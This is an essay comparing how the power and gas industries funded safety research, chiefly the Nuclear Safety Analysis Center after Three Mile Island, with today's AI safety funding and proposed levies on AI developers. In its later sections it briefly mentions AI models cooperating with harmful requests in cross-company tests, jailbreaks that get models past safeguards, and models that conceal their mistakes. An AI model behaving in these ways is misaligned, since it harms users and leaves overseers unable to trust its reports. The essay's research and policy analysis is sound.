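EPRI and GRI did most of their safety research inside programmes that also had other aims, so their budgets don't show a separate total for it. In 1981 EPRI had six technical divisions, none devoted to safety. GRI's plan for 1997 divided its work among 12 business units. One combined safety with environmental research, and FERC expected some projects in other units, such as transmission and distribution, to count as safety work too.

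GRI identified $90 million of core projects for 1997, half of what it planned to collect that year through regulated rates. That figure is only an upper limit on safety spending, because it also covered other kinds of core research. Safety spending is just as hard to separate in GTI's 2004 proposal. According to FERC's summary, its pipeline and network programmes aimed at lower costs and better reliability as well as safety, and a tool that finds corrosion without digging up the road, for example, serves all three aims.

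Safety and utilities' business interests also overlapped at EPRI, which sponsored work on transformers with nonflammable coolants. According to EPRI Journal's *Stepping Up Transformer Efficiency* (1979), these transformers would reduce the danger of fire, spare utilities the cost of firewalls and let them put substations inside buildings. US regulators now consider one of the leading candidates for the coolant, tetrachloroethylene, likely to cause cancer.

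The Nuclear Safety Analysis Center (NSAC) is easier to cost, because utilities paid for it separately from their EPRI dues.

### The Nuclear Safety Analysis Center

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, maintenance work at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania accidentally stopped the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. Someone had left two valves closed, so the emergency supply could not get through. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened but then stuck open. The reactor shut down within eight seconds, but its fuel went on producing heat while cooling water escaped through the valve. Misleading instrument readings made the system appear too full. Over about two hours, the water level fell below the top of the core.

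Engineers had analysed leaks like this before, but studies for plant licences had concentrated on the sudden bursting of a large pipe, according to EPRI Journal's *Nuclear Safety After TMI* (1980). There had also been a warning in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there noticed in time. Plants sent the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about 300 reports of safety-related events each month, but the NRC was often slow to review them, and the utilities had no system of their own for doing so.

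Within days of the accident, utility executives asked EPRI to investigate. NSAC was at work by mid-April, and a year later it had a staff of 50. The rest of EPRI often took three to six months to negotiate a research contract, but NSAC could meet a contractor, agree on the work and send a letter of intent the same afternoon.

NSAC's tentative budget for the rest of 1979 was $3.5 million. The private utilities' share for 1980 was $7.5 million, according to NRC's *Discussion of Progress, Status & Plans of the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center* (1980), a public meeting transcript. That share was about 3 percent of what EPRI raised in a year at the time. It understates EPRI's spending on nuclear safety, because publicly owned utilities also paid for NSAC, and EPRI's Nuclear Power Division did its own safety research.

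Every utility with a reactor contributed in 1979. By June 1980 some had not yet answered that year's request, but only one had said that a problem with its rates might prevent it from paying. The utilities had good reason not to free ride. After the accident, the NRC shut down every reactor made by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, for safety changes and stopped issuing new licences for months. The plant's owner was paying $24 million a month for replacement power, so $7.5 million would have covered little more than nine days of it.

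NSAC first worked out what had happened and published a detailed account in July 1979, relying as far as possible on data that the plant had recorded automatically. It also gave its findings to the presidential commission and the NRC's own investigators. It concluded that, for up to two hours into the accident, operators could have prevented core damage by properly using the water they had.

It then tried to make sure that utilities would not miss another Davis-Besse. Contractors read all the event reports, picked out those that might matter at other plants, and studied them in depth. By June 1980 this had revealed four recurring problems:

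- loss of power to instruments and controls
- sudden overcooling of the reactor
- relief and safety valves that opened by mistake or stuck open
- failures in emergency cooling

NSAC had begun a detailed study of each but could not yet say when it would finish.

NSAC set up a computer conferencing system called Notepad to spread warnings quickly. Utilities connected to it by telephone, using a portable terminal that cost about $1,500. Someone who found a crack in a turbine blade could ask whether other plants had had the same problem and start getting answers within an hour. By mid-1980, Notepad had more than 130 terminals at 42 utilities.

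NSAC faced an early test in February 1980, when the Crystal River plant in Florida lost power to some of its instruments and 43,000 gallons of slightly radioactive water spilled inside the containment building. A joint team from NSAC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a new industry body, was there within 20 hours. NSAC used Notepad that afternoon to urge other utilities to check that they could shut down safely without those instruments, and quite a few began their own studies. The team produced a preliminary report in 14 days. Notepad failed at the site, first because of a broken wire and then because of the local telephone service.

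The accident did not damage Crystal River's fuel. EPRI Journal credited operator training and procedures introduced after Three Mile Island. NSAC's analysis had contributed to many of those changes, but NRC had also ordered changes, so the outcome cannot be credited to NSAC alone.

NSAC also began a risk study of a reactor at Duke Power's Oconee plant in South Carolina. Such a study traces combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely each is. NSAC planned for about ten utility engineers to learn the method by working with its staff and contractors for a year. Duke would keep the finished model and update it with experience from operating the plant.

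The event programme continued but moved from NSAC to INPO, which joined it in early 1980 and took over its management after an exchange of responsibilities in 1981. NRC reviewed the programme in 1982 and noted that screening several thousand reports a year would be expensive for any one utility. If 60 utilities had each read 3,600 reports a year, they would have done 216,000 readings in total, while a central office needed to do only 3,600.

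### What INPO did

NSAC studied equipment and engineering, while INPO worked on how people ran the plants. Much of INPO's work was not research. It set standards for good operation, sent teams to each plant roughly once a year, and accredited training programmes. *Industry response to Three Mile Island* describes the two bodies as parts of a larger plan that also included mutual insurance against the cost of an accident.

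NSAC and INPO shared the Crystal River investigation. INPO was to issue any final recommendations that depended on plant visits and check that utilities acted on them, while NSAC would judge whether the utilities' answers were technically adequate. Research could show that a plant needed a safer shutdown procedure, but someone still had to visit the plant to see whether the operators were using it. A fund that paid only for work like NSAC's would not have covered those visits.

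This division makes it hard to measure what the research achieved. In June 1980 EPRI Journal claimed that NSAC and INPO had already improved nuclear safety, but it gave no measure. *40 Years After Three Mile Island*, published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, cites a later EPRI study to argue that American plants are nearly 100 times safer than the NRC's goals require. That figure compares plants with a target and does not separate NSAC's effect from those of the new regulations, better training and inspections that came in the same years.

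### A formula for pipeline fires

One of GRI's pipeline projects ended up in federal regulations. A large gas pipeline can burst and burn, and a company with thousands of miles of pipe needs to know where a fire would reach people. In 2000 Mark Stephens of C-FER Technologies, a Canadian engineering firm, developed a simple estimate for GRI:

r = 0.69 × √(p × d²)

Here r is the radius of the danger zone in feet, p is the pipe's maximum operating pressure in pounds per square inch, and d is its diameter in inches. The amount of gas feeding the fire rises with p × d², and the heat reaching a person falls with the square of the distance, so the distance at which the heat drops to a chosen limit grows with the square root of p × d². For a 30-inch pipe at 1,000 pounds per square inch, r is about 655 feet.

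In 2002 Congress required pipeline companies to assess the condition of their pipes where an accident could do the most harm. The Department of Transportation adopted the formula in its 2003 rule as a way to identify those places. Companies could draw the circle along their pipelines and look for clusters of buildings or places where people gathered. The areas subject to the rule contain about 7 percent of the country's gas transmission mileage, so companies could concentrate their inspections there.

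A pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, killed eight people in 2010 and showed the limits of this approach. The pipe was 30 inches wide and had a maximum pressure of 400 pounds per square inch, so GRI's formula gave a radius of 414 feet, but fire damage reached about 600 feet. The more serious failure was in the inspection. The formula helped Pacific Gas and Electric decide where to look, and the company had already classed the area as one where an accident would be especially harmful, but its inspection method could not detect the defective weld that burst.

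### Who calculated the benefits

The institutes produced most of the evidence that their research was worth its cost. EPRI's work on transformers shows how much such figures depended on their assumptions. In 1979 it was developing a new metal for transformer cores that would waste 60 percent less power than ordinary steel. Manufacturers used about 280,000 tons of core steel a year, and each pound wasted about 0.7 watts, so the saving from one year's production would be:

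280,000 × 2,000 lb × 0.7 W × 0.6 = 235 MW

EPRI valued each kilowatt saved at $1,000, which made the annual benefit about $235 million. The two research projects cost $7.2 million. EPRI's programme manager put the chance of success at about 50 percent, so the expected benefit from one year's transformers was roughly 16 times the cost of the research.

The comparison assumed that every new transformer would use the metal and that it would cost no more than steel. It also credited EPRI's projects with the whole gain, although Allied Chemical had invented the alloying technology and already sold it in other products. Manufacturers eventually sold transformers with cores made of the metal, but more than 40 years later most new American distribution transformers still used conventional steel.

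GRI made similar comparisons each year, including for projects it could not afford, and told FERC in 1997 that many beneficial projects were unfunded. GRI's Advisory Council agreed that the programme had fallen below the level its benefits justified, and FERC repeated this conclusion when it proposed a compulsory charge. Neither provided a separate calculation, so the argument still rested largely on GRI's own figures. The closest thing to an independent check came in 1991, when an appeals court found that GRI had discounted one project's costs but not its benefits.

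Safety benefits are even harder to calculate, because success means that an accident did not happen. In July 1979 the owner of Three Mile Island expected to spend about $500 million on cleaning up and restoring the damaged reactor. If another accident would have cost the same, NSAC needed to reduce its annual probability across the whole industry by only 1.5 percentage points to be worth $7.5 million a year:

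$7.5 million ÷ $500 million = 1.5 percent

Including replacement power, delays at other plants or harm to the public would lower that threshold. NSAC may well have met it, but serious accidents are too rare for anyone to tell by counting them.

### Who chose the projects

Utility managers had most of the influence at EPRI. In 1981 about 450 industry representatives sat on the task forces and committees that reviewed its programmes. According to *Industry self-regulation*, an EPRI conference paper, committees of utility managers reviewed every project. NSAC had its own committee of eight industry members, which met about every five weeks. Its chairman, Byron Lee of Commonwealth Edison, called it a technical board of directors. A separate group of outside scientists gave advice.

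EPRI's founders worried that industry committees might not understand the public's priorities, so they created an Advisory Council that included state utility commissioners. The council's job was to comment on EPRI's programmes to the president and the board, and it had no vote on projects. EPRI did not expect it to reach a consensus or settle disputes between supporters and opponents of the industry.

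GRI's Advisory Council had a similar role. GRI set it up at FERC's urging to bring in scientific, economic, consumer and environmental views. By 1997 at least one council member, William Hogan, also sat on GRI's board. This gave the council a direct link to GRI's decision-makers but made it a less independent judge of whether GRI deserved more money.

Gas customers were better protected because FERC could reject individual GRI projects. EPRI never had to submit its programme to a single regulator. A state commission that disliked EPRI's work could refuse to let a utility recover its dues from customers, but this was a crude way to object to one project. Without a single regulator, EPRI could respond more quickly to its members, as it did after Three Mile Island, but electricity customers had less chance than gas customers of stopping research they did not want.

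### Paying to sell more gas

GRI's critics complained that it used customers' money to help the industry sell gas, and some of the evidence came from the industry itself. At FERC's 1997 conference, the American Gas Association defended GRI by pointing out that gas had won 67 percent of the new home heating market, its highest share ever. The association credited this mainly to advances in technology. Appliance manufacturers warned that without GRI they might have to abandon some gas products.

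These benefits go first to gas companies and manufacturers. GRI's defenders replied that customers gained too. FERC agreed, and added that GRI's technologies had reduced the cost of gas for all classes of consumer. Whether customers gained varied from project to project, as the court rulings of 1989 and 1991 had shown.

FERC's 1997 proposal partly met the complaint. Under it, research on commercial and industrial equipment, vehicles and power generation would probably have moved to voluntary funding, which GRI expected to cover $45 million to $70 million of work. FERC also asked whether customers should pay at all, through pipeline rates, for bringing inventions to market. The Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate and the Fertilizer Institute were among the few participants that did not support continuing GRI.

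### Whether the industry shaped the findings

EPRI kept NSAC separate from its Nuclear Power Division, partly so that NSAC could form its own view. NSAC's director, Edwin Zebroski, told the NRC that the utilities had instructed the staff "not to pull any punches." He expected some people to see NSAC as controlled by the utilities and some utilities to see it as another regulator, and thought equal complaints from both sides would mean the balance was about right. Equal complaints are a weak test of balance, because the utilities, not the public, funded NSAC.

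Some of the staff also had employers with a stake in the findings. James Mallay, an NSAC project manager, was on loan from Babcock & Wilcox, where he had once managed safety analysis. The company had built the reactor at Three Mile Island. Others were on loan from Westinghouse and Commonwealth Edison. These staff knew the reactors well, and NSAC could hardly have worked so fast without them, but they would return to companies that could lose business if NSAC blamed a design.

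NSAC was also supposed to help preserve nuclear power. EPRI's president, Floyd Culler, said in 1979 that this depended on showing reactors were safe, and he warned against inventing "real solutions to imaginary problems." NRC soon proposed more than 200 new safety requirements, and NSAC helped the industry rank them, partly by their likely effect on safety. When NRC worried that a steam pipe might suddenly break and disable vital equipment, NSAC and EPRI supplied data showing that such pipes would either survive or leak gradually. The data may have been correct, but they also helped utilities resist an expensive requirement.

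*Industry self-regulation* describes a cardinal principle that EPRI did not negotiate with the NRC on behalf of utilities. EPRI provided technical evidence, and the utilities or their committees argued the case. This separated the two roles, but only slightly, since utility managers also helped choose which evidence EPRI would gather.

At least one of NSAC's conclusions proved too optimistic. In June 1980, EPRI Journal drew on work by NSAC's staff to describe the accident as "fully understood" and report that the metal around the fuel had partially melted. Engineers later put cameras and instruments into the reactor and found that about half of the core had melted. Government investigators had also underestimated the damage, so the mistake could have happened without industry bias. But the magazine was trying to calm public fears, which gave it a reason to sound more certain than the evidence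 allowed.

### Who could see the results

The public could get EPRI's technical information on request, but NSAC's reports on particular plants were more sensitive. At the 1980 meeting, NRC commissioner Victor Gilinsky asked whether it was normal to publish a report like the one on Crystal River. Zebroski answered that such reports went to the utility for its own information. NSAC had sent this one straight to NRC at the suggestion of an executive at the plant's owner, who thought it would look more independent that way.

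Zebroski expected NSAC to send future reports to NRC more slowly, because utilities wanted time to read the recommendations and prepare a response before newspapers got hold of them. He thought this would make little difference, since NRC's inspectors could read any report in a utility's files. The delay could still slow NRC's response to a dangerous fault.

Gilinsky was more concerned about whether other plants would get the warning. Lee assured him that the utility under investigation could not stop NSAC from sending a report to the other members. This was an important safeguard because a utility might otherwise have hidden a fault that other plants shared. Reactor manufacturers had access only to certain parts of Notepad. After taking over the event programme, INPO (1982) promised all utilities full access to its lessons, but did not promise this to the public.

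According to EPRI's lawyers, NSAC also had no legal duty to tell NRC about serious safety defects. Federal rules required this of companies that owned or supplied nuclear plants, but the lawyers considered EPRI exempt as a research organisation. Each utility that received an NSAC report therefore had to decide whether the contents were serious enough to pass on. Lee admitted that different people would reach different decisions, as they had in the past.

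## How AI safety research is funded and shared now

AI developers have no equivalent of the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, which in its first year received contributions from every utility with a reactor. They do most of their safety research in-house and put small sums into shared funds. Governments and philanthropists pay for much of the rest, and some of the philanthropists got their wealth from the AI companies.

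### What developers spend themselves

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it invests "heavily" in safety and in alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba credits AI companies with "substantial resources" for model safety. Neither statement includes an amount. No leading developer regularly publishes a safety budget that outsiders could compare with a rival's.

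Such a budget would be hard to define, much as EPRI's and GRI's safety spending is hard to separate from the rest. A company that trains its model to refuse requests for malware could call the cost safety research or product development. Computing costs are also hard to divide because the same chips run safety experiments and serve customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Safety experiments would have cost about $90 million if they took 1 percent of that computing and about $450 million if they took 5 percent. The difference is more than twice the largest grant described below, so any estimate of the industry's total depends mostly on a guess.

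In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, so the promise is poor evidence of what it spent.

Going public may not make these costs any clearer. Anthropic filed for a share sale on 26 October 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. That duty sets no minimum for safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This is one commentator's reading, but a company selling shares has reason to sound like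 a normal business.

### The Frontier Model Forum's fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. That October, the four companies and several philanthropists set up a fund of just over $10 million for independent safety research. The philanthropists included Schmidt Sciences, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in AI companies. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives only a combined total, so the companies may have paid much less than $10 million between them. Anthropic alone took in an average of $90 million a day in the first half of 2026.

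The fund has made two rounds of grants. In December 2025 the Forum named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, that together had already received more than $5 million (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*). They included small research groups, such as Apollo Research and SecureBio, and the University of Toronto. The fund had asked for proposals in late 2024, and AI developers released several generations of models in the year or so before the announcement.

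At first the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over. The developers' association now manages grants to people who study the developers' models. It knows which problems its members have, but it may be less keen to fund research that would embarrass them. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that tackle urgent obstacles. It mentioned no new contributions in its December announcement.

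### Government programmes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs a larger fund called the Alignment Project. It launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million (about $36 million) by early 2026, when it named its first 60 projects. Canadian and Australian government bodies contributed, as did companies and philanthropists. OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total.

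UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 and worked with the applicants on their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The winners include LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a group of economists led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are studying how rules and incentives might keep AI systems under control.

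UK AISI has awarded this money, but researchers have not yet received all of it, because UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. Some of the support is computing rather than cash. At the launch, the news site DIGIT put the cloud computing credits at up to £5 million, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* named Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic as suppliers of computing. Transformer also reported that the advisory board included Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board. The industry therefore advises the project as well as contributing to it, though advisers do not decide who gets a grant.

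UK AISI expected to open another round in the summer of 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely this year, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. In June, members of the team that ran the project, including UK AISI's chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, helped to found a non-profit called Resolution. Their departure may or may not have delayed the next round, but a laboratory that hired staff with a first grant cannot count on a second.

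The institute also runs a smaller programme on the wider effects of AI. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or £4 million at most. The grants fund research on protecting infrastructure and systems such as hospitals and financial markets, so little of the money is likely to produce methods for making the models themselves safer.

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The Tribune's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* reported that the company would provide this as $50 million of computing a year. Part is for Imperial College London and two laboratories led by Oxford and University College London, and most is for other researchers. Nvidia sells its chips for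 far more than they cost to make, so the pledge probably costs it less than $250 million. Researchers will still need other funding for salaries.

### Philanthropic money

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, promised $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026). The sum is more than four times what the Alignment Project's 60 winners won together. However, Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides it into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. A small part of the base will go to outside researchers and shared services.

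The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, plans to spend far more. In mid-2026 Zaremba reported that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under its AI Resilience programme, which covers biological threats, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. He did not say how much each area would get. The foundation also expected to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes within a year, and eventually $25 billion in AI resilience and medical research.

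The OpenAI Foundation has paid out much less, but its payments are growing fast. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief on its tax filing. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that. These figures cover all its programmes, including medicine.

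Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would give 5 percent of the company to a new fund for the public good, and its seven founders promised 80 percent of their fortunes to charity. At a company valuation of $2 trillion, the 5 percent stake would be worth $100 billion. But the fund may spend the money on causes such as helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, and La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) noted that neither Anthropic nor the OpenAI Foundation had published detailed plans for spending such sums.

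These gifts also tie safety funding to AI companies' share prices. If those prices collapsed, donations would shrink just as developers were looking for costs to cut.

| Funder and programme | Amount | Recipients | What has happened to the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers and philanthropists: AI Safety Fund | Just over $10 million since October 2023 | Independent researchers | Latest 11 recipients had received over $5 million by December 2025 |
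| Governments, companies and philanthropists: Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 projects | Awarded by early 2026, mostly payable in arrears |
| Coefficient Giving: Resolution | $160 million | One non-profit | Promised in July 2026, $52 million of it conditionally |
| OpenAI Foundation: AI Resilience | Over $130 million | Organisations working in four areas | Grants still being finalised in mid-2026 |
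| Nvidia: UK research | $250 million of computing | Universities and other researchers | Promised in October 2026, over five years |

Adding these amounts would be misleading because they cover different periods and mix cash with computing, and the OpenAI Foundation's figure includes work that has little to do with making models safer. The total would also leave out developers' own spending, which may be larger than all of them.

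### Who gains from the research

Some safety research would also improve a company's products. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford have an Alignment Project grant to study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Developers cannot easily predict which of many possible models a training run will produce. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which might make the result easier to predict and to steer towards safer behaviour. The project will also test whether a change to part of the model speeds up training and improves performance. A developer would pay for that work itself, so the case for a grant depends on the research that companies would neglect or keep to themselves.

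Other research helps every developer about equally. With support from the AI Safety Fund, SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, which examines whether a model could help someone with dangerous laboratory work on viruses (Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*). Tools for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, can also serve many developers, though they may need adapting to different models. A careful account of an accident can be just as widely useful, as NSAC's study of Three Mile Island was to reactor owners.

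Some findings are too dangerous to publish at once. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and a description of a new one helps attackers until developers can block it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum therefore share information about threats and vulnerabilities with each other, and the Forum issued a progress update on this sharing in February 2026. It has also published a general framework on jailbreaks and is accepting public comments on it until 21 December. Outsiders can judge the framework, but they have little way of checking whether members warn each other promptly. A developer outside the Forum may get no warning, even if its model has the same weakness.

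### What developers share

Developers publish a good deal of safety research and sometimes the software behind it. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to test other models for harmful behaviour. But publication is voluntary, so a company can withhold a method that gives it an advantage or a result that makes its product look unsafe.

Joint testing is rarer. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published what they found. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than its own to cooperate with harmful requests. Exchanges like this can reveal faults that a company's own tests miss. But the models were already on sale, so the findings could not affect their release.

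Outsiders' access to models depends on who they are. UK AISI has "priority access to top models", while most academics have much the same access as a paying customer. They can send a model questions and study the answers, but they usually cannot examine its internal workings. The Alignment Project can help with the cost by giving researchers credits to use commercial models. Some interpretability research requires deeper access, which funding alone cannot secure because the developer has to agree to it.

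Inspecting particular companies is separate from research. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and check what it does, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would accept these evaluators without waiting for its rivals but would slow its development only if the whole industry did.

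A finding that a company's new model conceals its mistakes is mainly useful for deciding what to do about that model, whereas every developer can use a method for detecting such concealment in any model. The nuclear industry divided its work similarly, with INPO inspecting plants and NSAC studying the engineering. The AI Safety Fund counts as research funding even when it pays to develop new tests, but running those tests on one company's model before release is an inspection. Counting the cost of inspections as research would overstate the size of the shared effort.

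### Whether shared research is short of money

Resolution argues that developers have far more resources for building dangerous systems than non-profits have for making them safe. Irving called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" when the Alignment Project began. Free riding among competing developers is a plausible reason for this shortage.

Resolution and Irving were both raising money for this research, and the number of rejected applications does not prove an unmet need for funding. The Alignment Project funded about 7 percent of its applicants, and the AI Safety Fund's latest round funded at most 11 percent. Many researchers clearly want grants, but some of the rejected proposals may have been weak. The 41 proposals that UK AISI shortlisted and then turned down are better evidence of unmet need, because its staff had thought them worth developing.

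The opposing view is that customers already pay for much of this work. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026. A business that lets an AI agent into its accounts or software needs to trust it, and a developer whose agents deleted files or leaked secrets would soon lose sales. The Indian Express also reported that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, so developers sometimes put safety ahead of speed, whatever their motive.

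Companies have the strongest commercial reason to prevent failures that their customers notice and suffer themselves. They have much less commercial reason to prevent a model from helping a stranger make a pathogen, since most of the victims would not be customers. Even Zaremba, who writes for a foundation whose wealth depends on OpenAI, thinks companies' own spending is not enough and that society also needs independent institutions to evaluate models.

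The small size of the AI Safety Fund is consistent with the view that competition leaves shared research underfunded. Four companies with an obvious common interest have raised just over $10 million in three years, even with help from philanthropists. But the companies may also prefer to do the research themselves and publish it, as they often do. Outsiders can't tell how much shared research the companies support without seeing their safety budgets.

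Lack of cash probably isn't what stops them. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. Philanthropic money is also becoming easier to get. Coefficient Giving, for example, took only six weeks from its first conversation with Resolution to a confirmed grant. Resolution says the challenge for non-profits is turning additional money into progress.

Finding people is part of that challenge. Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and its first recruits came from UK AISI and Timaeus, another research group. It pays well above the usual rates for non-profits and universities but cannot match the shares that leading developers offer. If a research body doubled its salary budget and pay in the field rose by half, it could employ only a third more people.

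## Collecting a levy from AI developers

A levy could give shared safety research an income that does not depend on gifts or on AI companies' share prices. GRI had such an income because FERC already controlled the prices charged by the pipelines that collected it. No American regulator controls the price of an AI model, and most of the politicians who now want to tax AI want to spend the money on other things.

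### Proposals so far

Nobody appears to have proposed a utility-style levy for AI, in which a regulator would make every frontier developer pay into a common research fund. Several proposals contain part of the idea.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) comes closest. Developers would have to pay the government to insure them against disasters that private insurers could not cover. The government would use some of the money to top up whatever developers chose to give to shared safety research. If their contributions to a project were c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project would receive:

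(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If five developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $20 million, making $25 million in all. If one of them withdrew, the total would fall to $16 million, so each developer's $1 million adds $9 million to the total. In the ten-firm example, a dollar spent on divisible research returned only about 27 cents to the firm that spent it. If each dollar bought nine dollars of research, it would return about $2.40, and the firm would gain by contributing. Developers would have to buy the insurance but could choose whether to contribute to the research.

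The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants developers to be required to devote a minimum share of their computing to transparent safety research, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Each developer would still run its own programme. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls for a common fund, mainly to pay outsiders to assess the companies' models, which is closer to inspection than to research. *Data Taxation*, a forum post, proposes taxing training data to slow the development of more general AI, and mentions safety research as one use for the proceeds. A commentary in The Asset lists safety research among the causes that an earmarked AI tax might support.

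Other proposals would encourage developers to spend more themselves. In 2023 a group of prominent AI researchers urged companies and governments to put at least a third of their AI research money into safety and ethical use (Insurance Journal, *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers*, 2023). ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) suggests a 25 percent tax credit for companies that increase their spending on security research and publish the results. A developer with $40 million of qualifying research would get $10 million back from taxpayers. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) combines similar credits with tax penalties for companies that fall short.

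General taxes on AI have attracted far more political interest. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from a fee on data centres' water to public ownership of AI companies. A House bill would tax AI use to pay for housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to finance a fund for workers (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would take half the stock of large AI companies and pay the public an annual dividend. *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (Reason, 2026), a hostile account from a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill would also cover companies such as Tesla and Dell.

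The proposed tax that most resembles a research levy came from the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company. He suggested charging developers 1 to 1.5 percent of their revenue from AI models sold in Europe and putting the money into a fund for writers, artists and other creators. Tech Jack Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*, which relays a news agency report, notes that developers would get legal certainty about copyright in return. A safety levy would give them no similar benefit unless it also came with some legal protection.

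### New York's charge for oversight

New York will charge AI developers for regulating them under its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert.

The charge applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue, including that of their affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars them from developing, deploying or operating such a model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the cost of administering the law. The state's Department of Financial Services will divide that cost among them "pro rata", but the law does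 not specify the basis for calculating each share. A developer that fails to pay on time faces a penalty equal to the amount it owes.

This is a regulatory fee. It can pay officials to read incident reports, but not scientists to develop better ways of controlling AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives an older example of such a fee, which tobacco companies pay to help finance their own regulation by the federal Food and Drug Administration. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, Anthropic has drafted a federal bill under which AI companies might pay the salaries of the independent evaluators who judge their models. A research levy would need a law that names research as a purpose.

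### Who would bear the cost

Unlike a gas pipeline, an AI developer would have no regulator to build the levy into its prices. It could raise prices itself, but how much of the levy customers paid would depend on how they and the developers responded to a change in price.

Economists measure these responses as elasticities. The supply elasticity, Eₛ, is the percentage by which sellers would increase the amount they offer if the price rose by 1 percent. The demand elasticity, E_d, is the percentage change in the amount customers would buy. It is normally negative, so the formula uses its absolute value:

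buyers' share of the levy = Eₛ ÷ (Eₛ + |E_d|)

Suppose a customer spends $1 million a year on AI and the levy is 0.5 percent, or $5,000. If supply elasticity is 2 and demand elasticity is −1, buyers bear 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or two-thirds, of the levy. The customer would pay about $3,333 more, and the developer would absorb the other $1,667.

These elasticities are invented. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, says economists still need to model how much of the tax companies would pass on. The formula also assumes a competitive market, but only a few companies sell the most capable models. It still helps identify what would affect developers' share of the levy. If developers cannot get more chips, they cannot easily expand supply, so they would bear most of the levy. They would also bear more of it if customers could easily switch to a cheaper model.

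### What to charge

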